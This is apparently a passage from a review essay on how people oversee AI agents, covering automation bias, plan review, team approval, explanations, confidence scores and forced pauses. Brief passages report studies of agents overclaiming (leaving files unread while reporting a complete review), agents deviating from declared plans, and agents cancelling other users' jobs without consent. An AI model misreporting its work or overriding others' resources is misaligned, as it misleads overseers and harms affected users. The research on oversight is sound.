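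This example combines findings from different groups of people. A study that followed the same leads for several months could test whether the pattern is common. A lead who lost trust in the agent's dates would probably also trust its merges somewhat less. But Biswas and colleagues found only partial carry-over between tasks, so a lead could still trust the agent too much on merges and too little on dates.

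## Can people tell a good AI-made plan from a flawed one?

The lead in that example could have avoided most of the loss by judging each proposal on its merits instead of by its type, but that may be hard to do. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people trusted an agent's flawed plans about as often as its sound ones.

### Six plans, three of them flawed

The 248 participants, recruited online, worked with an agent to complete six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. For each task, the agent wrote a plan of numbered steps and then carried it out, turning each main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer.

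About half of the participants could edit the plans before the agent started. Within each half, some people approved, corrected or replaced each action during execution, while the others left execution to the agent. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

Three of the plans were sound, and the other three each had a flaw:

- **Currency exchange:** The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one main step, so the agent made only the first.
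- **Credit card:** The user gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for looking up the full number.
- **TV repair:** The plan ended with a needless step, sending the user the booking details, which matched none of the actions available to the agent. In the paper's example, the agent submitted the repair request twice.

Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out each plan "can provide a correct outcome". He and colleagues counted a yes as calibrated if they had given the plan full marks, and a no as calibrated if they had not. Between 3% and 27% of answers about flawed plans were calibrated, depending on the plan and the group, compared with 75% to 97% of answers about sound plans. The average was about 50%, the same as someone would score by trusting every plan.

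The high scores on sound plans therefore don't show good judgement. Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted them 87% of the time whether they were sound or flawed, so their discrimination, in signal-detection terms, was zero.

The group that controlled neither the plan nor the execution shows how little trust had to do with results:

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted the plan | Agent completed the task correctly |
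| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | Missing step | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | Needless step | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | None | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

The table also shows a weakness in the scoring. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so people had some reason to trust it. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Scoring people by outcomes instead doesn't improve their results much. If trust was unrelated to whether a particular run succeeded, people in this group were right just over half the time, no better than someone who trusted everything.

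The flaw in the currency plan was also peculiar because it depended on a rule from the tutorial, that each main step could produce only one action. Participants who forgot this rule would reasonably think the plan was complete, since it mentioned both transactions. The stakes were low too, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. On the other hand, people in a pilot study had rated the tasks for all three flawed plans as riskier, which should have made participants more suspicious of those plans.

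The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now badly out of date, and a current agent would make fewer mistakes like these. The finding about people may still apply, because a missing step is no easier to notice when a better model leaves it out.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to replicating He and colleagues' study with a newer model. It showed 214 people plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw, which carried over into the draft. Participants' feedback was less accurate on the flawed work than on the sound work, as the earlier results would suggest. But this is weak support for those results, because one of the two sound tasks was a deliberately easy warm-up and, according to the paper, its adjusted statistical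 model showed the opposite pattern.

### Editing helped one plan and harmed others

People who could edit the plans were no better at judging them, although 104 of the 121 edited at least one. Their edits raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 on a five-point scale. The agent then completed both transactions for 10% to 13% of these participants, up from none without edits, but the exchange still failed for the great majority.

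The same freedom made the sound plans worse. All three started with a perfect score of 5.0 and ended with averages between 4.3 and 4.8. When people edited the alarm plan and let the agent execute it, the alarms were set correctly 75% of the time, compared with 95% when nobody interfered. Some participants may have made changes only because the experiment invited them to, so a lead with a plain "approve" button might leave a good plan alone.

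People who could edit the plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. Their lower confidence didn't improve their judgement, though some loss of confidence in the flawed plans would have been appropriate.

### Why a flawed plan looks fine

Nothing in a written plan shows that a step is missing. To notice that nobody is going to look up the full card number, the reader has to work out what a complete plan would contain, which is largely the work they wanted the agent to do. The project lead has the same problem if the merged testing task no longer includes payments. Everything on the board may be correct, so the lead has to remember that payments also need testing.

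A step in a flawed plan can also look sensible on its own. Sending the customer their booking details sounds like good service, and only somebody who knew what the agent could do could tell that this step would cause trouble. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them seem trustworthy. That is plausible, but they did not test untidy versions of the same plans.

A change can even delay tasks that the board doesn't link to the edited ones. Suppose Ben is due to write the price list from Monday to Wednesday, and two translators have kept Thursday and Friday free to translate it. The agent proposes that Ben take over Ana's task of setting up a demonstration account, which takes two days and is due on Tuesday. This looks sensible because Ana is overloaded and Ben knows how to do the task. But Ben then sets up the account first and finishes the price list on Friday,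 so the translators can't start until the following Monday, when they may not be available.

The lead could follow every link from the demonstration account and still miss this delay. The account and the price list both need Ben's time, but neither depends on the other, so the board has no arrow between them. Unless the software shows the consequences, the lead has to look up what else Ben is doing that week and then check who is waiting for that work.

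AI systems also do badly when they work on part of a plan without seeing the rest. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on repairing plans for solving arithmetic problems, including by merging two parallel steps. When the model rewrote the whole plan, the merged version led to the right answer 76% of the time. This fell to 2% when it saw only the selected steps and had to keep their connections to the rest of the plan unchanged. It rose to 40% when the model could see the whole plan while rewriting those steps. A person who reviews a merge by reading only the two task descriptions has a similarly limited view.

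### What people do with a plan they can change

Studies of tools that let people and agents plan together have mostly measured whether people feel in control. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) tested a document editor in which an agent proposes a plan and the user can rewrite its steps, do some of them personally, and revise the plan as results come in. Sixteen researchers used it on questions from their own projects and compared it with an ordinary chat assistant. They gave the editor a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, compared with 3 for the chat assistant, but found the two about equally useful and easy to use.

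These researchers edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and accepted most of the others as proposed. Feng and colleagues did not plant flaws or check which steps needed changing, so this could reflect either good judgement or inattention. Seven of the researchers then used the tool in their own work for a week and kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab. They tended to keep the strategic decisions and the close reading. One often kept the last step because they didn't trust the agent with the project's main idea, which nobody had tried before.

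*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a tool that asks people to approve the agent's plan and then its riskier actions. In a study with 12 people, participants often edited the plan, usually to add their own preferences. They were less demanding about the work that followed. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website to look up its prices, but trusted the result anyway. Another accepted five recipes after noticing that there should have been six.

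So people seem to use plan review mainly to say what they want. This is useful because the agent often lacks that information, and it fits the evidence that developers step in most often when an agent has misunderstood the task. But it also means that an edited or rejected plan isn't evidence that someone checked it for mistakes. For example, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but they may be rejecting workable plans they dislike and approving flawed ones that match what they asked for.

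A reviewer who knows how the task should go could add much more. *Magentic-UI* tested this with simulated users, which were AI models playing the part of a person, on 162 questions that required research on the web and in files. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan. With a simulated user that ran on a stronger model but had no plan, it answered 42.6%, so having the plan helped more than having a stronger model. But the simulated users also supplied the final answer when the agent had none, and unlike people, they didn't get bored or settle for an incomplete result.

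### Reviewing the plan, each step or the finished result

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers overseeing agents by setting limits beforehand, drafting plans with the agent, watching it work and reviewing what it produces. Each of these can catch mistakes that the others can't.

He and colleagues compared the effects of letting people edit an agent's plan and control its steps. On average, the agent completed 54% of tasks correctly when people could do neither, 47% when they could only edit the plan, 53% when they could only control the steps, and 56% when they could do both. These differences were not statistically significant, but the effect of controlling the steps varied by task. It raised success on the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%, because people could reject the wrong itinerary when the agent chose it. It did not help with the currency exchange,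 which failed every time. The second transaction had no step of its own, so the agent never asked anyone about it. Reviewing steps helps people catch wrong actions, but it doesn't alert them to missing steps.

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents with a common, general-purpose set-up kept to the structure of their declared plan in only 22% to 45% of runs. Many of those departures were probably mistakes, because on one benchmark, software that held the agent to its plan raised the agent's success rate from 48% to 92%. Departing from a plan can still be sensible when circumstances change.

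The best comparison of reviewing work step by step with reviewing a finished result is a study of spreadsheets, where a wrong formula can produce a believable number. For *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built PISTA, an agent that pauses after each important change, shows the formula and explains it. The user can correct that step or try a different approach before the agent goes on. Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

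| Average per person | Reviewing each step | Reviewing the finished result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per instruction to the agent | 12.9 | 27.6 |

People clearly understood more of what the agent had done when they followed it step by step, and they could correct it with shorter instructions. It is doubtful that they also produced better spreadsheets, because the difference in completed work was tiny and, with 16 people, the difference in problems found could be due to chance. PISTA also listed its assumptions for users to check before it started, so the pauses may not explain all of the benefit.

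Participants trusted PISTA more, and Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in the work helps people calibrate their trust. Their results don't establish that, because trust rose while the quality of the work barely changed. One participant said that trusting PISTA more made thorough checking feel less necessary. If others react the same way, step review could gradually lead people to check less carefully, and it depends on careful checking to work.

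There are signs that people check AI output less carefully when work is longer or more routine. He, Kim and colleagues watched 13 people repair faulty plans in sessions of one to three hours. Ten preferred to inspect a plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their repairs. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted answers that merely looked plausible, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. In interviews, practitioners described supervising the agent less closely as they became more confident in it, and one had almost stopped reviewing because of pressure to deliver.

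Checking an agent's work at a few well-chosen points may use people's time better than checking every step or only the end result. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming it only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. People who catch a mistake early have less to redo. For a project lead, a good time to check would be just before a change commits somebody's time, such as when the agent is about to give Ben another task.

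One advantage of finished results is that people can compare them with what they asked for. After the agent had carried out the plans in He and colleagues' experiment, participants correctly judged whether to trust the outcome 64% of the time, compared with the 52% they would have scored by trusting every outcome. When judging the plans, they did no better than if they had trusted every one. Most participants still trusted the outcome of the Japan task, even though the itinerary usually conflicted with the request.

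An agent's summary is a poor substitute for looking at the result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on review tasks and found that they left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. A lead who reads "checked all calendars, no conflicts" should therefore open at least one of the important calendars.

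Reviewing results also means something different for a launch plan than for a spreadsheet, because the team hasn't started its work when the agent finishes rearranging the board. The lead can check that the agent made the changes it promised and can easily correct them at this stage. But to judge whether the changes are good, the lead has to predict what will happen when people follow the plan, which is the kind of judgement He and colleagues' participants found so difficult. The translators' idle Thursday, for example, won't be easy to see until that day.

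## What changes when the plan belongs to a team?

A team knows more than its lead. The translators, for example, could have spotted the gap in their week at once if somebody had shown them the proposal. But in studies that compared pairs or groups with individuals, the extra people did not reliably catch more of the automation's mistakes.

### Adding a second reviewer

Skitka's second laboratory study compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, using the same gauges, map and imperfect aid as her first. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

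Having a partner made no significant difference. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 (54%) of its six wrong instructions. If two partners' mistakes were unrelated, both would follow only about 29% of the wrong instructions, or 1.8 of six. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, but it could have missed a small one.

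The co-pilots may have been too busy with their sums, or each student may have relied on the other. Skitka discusses "social loafing", people's tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. She cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Students who were told about automation bias beforehand followed 2.6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for those given the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. NASA also ran a parallel study with professional pilots, which showed that experienced crews still make these errors. It tested only crews of two, so it didn't show whether two pilots do better than one.

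Loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a project lead working alone finds 80% of flaws. If two reviewers each relax and find only 50%, and their misses are unrelated, together they find 75%. Two people who read the same summary will probably do worse, because they tend to miss the same things. A second reviewer adds more if they know something the first doesn't, as Ana does about the payment tests.

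Asking a colleague whether they checked isn't a safe substitute for checking. The professional pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues were prone to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

### Groups that have to agree

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people, all recruited online. Participants predicted whether six real defendants would reoffend within two years, after seeing predictions from COMPAS, an algorithm several US states have used. Each group discussed each case in a chat room and had to agree on an answer.

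| | Individuals | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Made the right prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Groups accepted more good advice and more bad advice than individuals did, and were no better at telling the two apart. The averages imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.26 for individuals and 0.24 for groups.

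One reason may be that some groups used the AI to settle disagreements. In the chat logs, one member wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Suppose each person independently sides with the AI 60% of the time. Groups of three that go with the majority will follow it 65% of the time, and pairs that break ties in its favour will follow it 84% of the time. Across the experiment's 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, that averages 74%, almost exactly the observed rate, without anyone trusting the AI more.

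Not every group used the AI this way, but the calculation shows how much a rule for ties matters. If the same pairs had followed the AI only when both members agreed with it, they would have followed it 36% of the time. A team that keeps its existing plan whenever people disagree will accept fewer proposals, both good and bad.

Working in a group had some advantages. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Group members were also more confident when they correctly overruled the AI, so a colleague's support may make it easier for a lead to refuse a proposal. Group members gave the AI more credit for correct decisions than individuals did, but did not differ significantly in how much they blamed it for wrong ones.

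The best reason to consult a team about a launch plan is that its members know different things. The experiment didn't test this, because everyone saw the same facts about each defendant. Colleagues who each know part of the plan might do better. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that deciding in teams may have helped an algorithm succeed, but it could not compare teams with individuals directly.

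### Who asks, who approves and who does the work

The number of reviewers matters less if none of them has to do the extra work a change creates. Suppose Carla, who runs marketing, asks the agent to find a way to launch a week earlier. The lead approves its proposal, which gives Ana's task to Ben. The new date saves Carla six hours of rebooking adverts and saves the lead two hours of meetings, but Ben has to work 12 extra hours. The team works four more hours in total, but the person who prompted the agent and the person who approved the change both work less.

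Even a careful, considerate lead could approve this, because the launch date may be feasible and the board doesn't show Ben's lost evenings. A second approver from marketing would probably miss them too, but Ben would notice them immediately.

Sometimes the lead both prompts the agent and approves the result. That removes one chance to catch a mistake, because people tend to check whether a plan does what they wanted. Ben is still the person most likely to see what the lead left out.

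*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one user, reports that these assistants may follow the person with less authority, bypass a required approval, or leave it unclear whose decision they are carrying out.

Ranking users by authority partly solves this problem. In the benchmark from *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a shared workspace must satisfy everyone's instructions where it can and prioritize the person with more authority when instructions conflict. That could settle a dispute between Carla and the lead over the launch date. It doesn't protect Ben, who hasn't given the agent any instructions and would be outranked by the lead if he did. The ranking also doesn't determine whether he has a formal right to challenge the change.

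### When the agent has a job title

Naming one person as accountable should discourage reviewers from leaving the checking to each other. However, making people accountable reduced errors in Skitka and colleagues' experiment but not in the one with airline pilots. Accountability becomes even less clear when a company presents its agent as a member of staff.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to check up to five documents with planted errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but one group read that an AI tool had drafted them, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that the author was Alex, a human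 employee who reported to them.

Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared among managers whose own organisations already listed agents on their charts:

| Managers in organisations that list AI agents | With the "AI tool" label | Change with the "AI employee" label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of errors found | 37% | down 7 points |
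| Asked for another reviewer when a needless request carried a penalty | 50% | up 22 points |
| Share of accountability they gave themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Share of accountability they gave the AI | 19% | up 8 points |

These results are less certain than the average effect because this subgroup probably had only about 60 managers per label. The increase in requests for another reviewer is the clearest result, while the shift in accountability is statistically borderline. The labels also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers read that they had only recently started using the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier, which might have seemed a reason to check ALEX-3's work less.

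Accounts of the study sometimes fail to distinguish the subgroup from everyone else. The consultancy BCG's summary of the article *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, without mentioning that the effect was confined to a minority.

In an interview for Dunham's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026), Wiles describes the requests for another reviewer as managers "kicking it down the road". That seems a little harsh, because the experiment rewarded managers for asking for help if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and the average manager in this subgroup found fewer than half. With the "AI employee" label, they checked less well, but their decisions about whether to ask for help were right about 17 points more often. On a real team, asking for help is useful only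 if the next reviewer doesn't assume that the first has already done the work.

Blaming the agent also leaves nobody responsible for putting things right. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes a company that calls its agent Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. An agent can't be penalized or make up for the evenings Ben lost. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes, which is sensible, though her experiment didn't test it. For the launch board, the owner should answer for the effect on people's workloads as well as for the launch date. Otherwise, they will have little reason to look for Ben's 12 hours.

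### One agent for everyone, or one each

Carla, Ana and Ben might each have their own agent, all working on the same plan. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent that serves everyone. It used 77 simulated scenarios in which invented users, not real teams, shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code.

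Separate agents did worse than a single agent in all four settings, even when they could message each other. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible result from the computing budget, compared with 64% for a single agent. The gap was smaller in the code queue, where separate agents achieved 81% and a single agent achieved 92%. For group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as separate agents did.

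Some of the failures resemble those of human groups. When the computing teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent, with instructions to rank jobs by value, made teams of four and eight outperform the single agent.

But putting one agent in charge didn't help with the group orders and bookings. In these scenarios, one user asked for something specific, such as an early meal because of a medication schedule. Other agents almost always sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it in time in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran the cases in which Opus 5 had failed:

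| Change to the system | Request honoured in the rerun |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46% |
| Only a lead agent could place the order | 47% |
| The agent had to read its messages before placing the order | 73% |

If human teams work similarly, naming the lead as the only approver won't help Ben much unless the lead also hears from him before approving. But these were software agents with a particular messaging system, and a human lead can miss Ben's objection for reasons that a rule about unread messages wouldn't fix.

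A good result for the group can also hide harm to one of its members. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the score counted the total value of completed work. By that measure, an agent that took over Ben's week for a more valuable task would look successful.

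The single agent also received every user's request, an advantage it might not have in a real office. People don't tell a shared agent everything, particularly if their colleagues or manager might see what they say.

### Studies of agents in real teams

There is little direct research on AI agents that change a real team's boards, rosters or documents, and no good estimate of how often these teams approve bad changes. *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (2026) cites a review that found a lack of empirical research on how AI affects the quality of work in sprints, the short periods many software teams divide their projects into.

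The closest study of shared documents is *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025). For a week, 30 people in 14 teams worked on writing projects in an editor where they could create shared AI agents. Participants treated an agent's profile as the territory of the person who wrote it, but the agent's output as shared. If teams treat planning agents the same way, Ben may hesitate to change the instructions of Carla's agent even if the software lets him.

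Lehmann and colleagues let the agents comment on the text but not edit it, partly because co-writers can take an edit as criticism. This kept people in control, but the study therefore didn't test how teams respond when an agent changes their work directly. Its evidence comes from usage logs and interviews, which don't measure how many bad suggestions the teams accepted.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) studies an agent with more freedom, which works in a team's chats, documents, code and bug tracker and can act without being asked. Every member signed a consent form before the agent joined their team, and could limit which of their files it opened. That gives people a say in whether to have an agent, but Ben could agree to have one and still object when it hands him Ana's task.

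The same agent doesn't use one-to-one conversations when it works in group channels. This protects people's privacy, but it can make a shared plan worse. If Ben had told the agent about his holiday in a private chat, it could not have used that information when rearranging the team's tasks.

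## Do explanations, confidence scores and forced pauses improve reliance?

Adding reviewers doesn't reliably catch more of an agent's mistakes, so designers often try to make each reviewer think harder instead. The agent on the launch board could explain why it proposes merging the testing tasks, give a confidence score, or ask for the project lead's own view before showing the proposal. These measures have reduced over-reliance in some experiments, but it is less clear that they improve decisions overall, because people who become warier of bad advice often reject more good advice too.

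### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people spot the bad ones, using 1,626 participants recruited online. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. Those with AI help saw the answer and confidence score of an AI about as accurate as they were. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law-school questions.

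Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to see and people learned from them to be careful.

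The law-school questions were a particularly hard test because participants saw a plausible reason to agree whichever answer the AI chose. The explanations for right answers came from a preparation book, and the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same style. The explanations didn't fix the main problem Guo and colleagues identified, which was misjudging which answers to accept.

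*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often don't improve decisions. Making explanations longer or shorter doesn't easily solve this, because one study in the review found that complex explanations overloaded people, while another found that very simple ones left them especially vulnerable to wrong advice.

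Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that explanations fail when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

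- In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance.
- Written directions ("left, left, up") worked no better than having no explanation.
- When the software coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

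These results fit the checking rule. Suppose an explanation shortens a check from six minutes to one, and the lead still finds 80% of flaws. If each missed flaw wastes five hours, checking becomes worthwhile once about 0.4% of proposals are flawed, down from 2.5%.

The mazes made explanations unusually useful, though, because every wrong answer came with visible proof of the error. A launch plan offers no such proof. The explanation "These two tasks overlap" gives the lead a reason to approve the merge but nothing to check. "The merged task keeps 11 of the 14 tests and drops these three" would let the lead spot the missing payment tests in seconds. The software would have to compile that list from the original tasks, because an agent that has overlooked the payment tests will probably leave them out of its explanation too.

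Explanations can also save experts time. In Microsoft's trial of its own agent for sorting emails that staff had reported as possible scams, analysts who used the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute, and their verdicts were more accurate. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, credits the agent's explanations with part of the gain in efficiency. But analysts who accept a good agent's verdicts without checking them will also become faster and more accurate, so these gains aren't evidence of calibrated trust.

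### Confidence scores

A confidence score could show people which advice to check. In the beer task, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than the AI alone (84%) or people alone (82%). But everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so we can't tell how much the score contributed.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested confidence labels with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the labels and the AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The label suited the answer on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), was the wrong way round on seven, and was medium on five.

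The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled "high" and wrong advice "low", but by only two points when the labels were reversed. People who had first answered wrongly mostly corrected themselves when right advice was labelled "high", but mostly stayed wrong when it was labelled "low". A "high" label on wrong advice also reduced accuracy, though most people who had started with the right answer kept it.

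A real system probably couldn't produce a gain as large as 20 points. Fregosi and colleagues counted a confidence label as well calibrated only if it matched whether that particular answer was right, which nobody can know in advance. Calibration normally means that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, so even a perfectly calibrated agent will sometimes give a bad proposal a high confidence score. Participants also saw well and poorly calibrated labels mixed together, so nobody learned what working with a consistently calibrated AI was like. The two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, which may also explain some of the gap.

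The experiment is stronger evidence that people follow confidence labels than that they can judge whether those labels are reliable. A project team would also struggle to judge this. If an agent scores 20 proposals at 90% and 17 turn out to be sound, that result is about as likely from an agent that is right 80% of the time as from one that is right 90% of the time.

A lead also has to know how high a score must be to justify approval. If the lead should refuse any proposal with more than a one-in-eleven chance of a flaw, as in the earlier example, the score must be at least about 91%. A score of 90% is slightly too low, though many people would find it reassuring.

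### When are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Providing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

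That counts against either measure as a general remedy, but it is compatible with the maze results. The average mixes explanations that make checking easier with ones that don't, and results varied widely between experiments. It also covers only performance, so it could hide a fall in over-reliance if a rise in under-reliance offset it. The experiments predate today's agents and mostly involved choosing from a fixed set of options.

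What mattered much more was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One group of experiments illustrates this with an AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
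| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a lead who knows the customers well may improve an agent's choice of launch date but do harm by second-guessing its search for duplicate tasks. Explanations and confidence scores can't fully make up for a reviewer's lack of knowledge about the question.

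### Making people think first

People may also have the knowledge they need but not use it. A "cognitive forcing function" interrupts them so that they think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. One made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

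Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove on a quarter of the questions. For that part of the task, the results were:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forced thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
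| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking cut over-reliance by a quarter, with no significant difference between the three versions. But on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, forced thinking made people about five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the benefit. It could still be worthwhile for a team that loses far more time when it accepts a flawed change than when it rejects a good one.

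The effect was also weaker on the full task, which counted both the ingredient removed and its replacement. Buçinca and colleagues found that over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

They report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this is weak. On a five-point scale, participants' average wish to use the system frequently was 3.62 with forced thinking and 3.78 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The claim rests mainly on the finding that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation may exist just because people who like an AI follow it more. Participants did find the forced-thinking designs more complex, and a lead might come to resent waiting 30 seconds for every proposal.

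Later studies suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Romeo and Conti describe a 2024 experiment by Agudo and others in which people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But in a 2023 study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and others, seeing the AI's advice first improved accuracy, although wrong advice then had more influence. Doctors who gave their own diagnosis first sometimes kept it when the AI disagreed. The analysts in the farming cooperative trial, however, often abandoned their own opinions when the agent disagreed, so having an opinion first isn't complete protection.

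### Questions about the plan itself

Ghosh and colleagues tested forced thinking on plans written by a language model, so their experiment is the closest to the lead's situation. Participants first said how ready they thought the AI's plan and draft were. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to choose a step and identify what the AI must have assumed. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

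Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Combining it with the what-if question was no better and may have been worse. But participants considered the what-if question more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

A question about assumptions could work well for the merged testing task, because a lead who has to say what the merge assumes about payments may remember that the bank wants separate tests. But the researchers gave participants a list of possible assumptions to choose from. On a live board, an AI would probably have to write that list, and could leave out the assumption that matters. The lead would also have to pick the right step to ask about.

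There is little evidence yet on how such interruptions work with language models. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026) still list delays, timely cues and nudges as open design questions in their workshop proposal, *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*. They warn that such measures may reduce people's control or make a system less pleasant to use.

### Warnings and practice with failures

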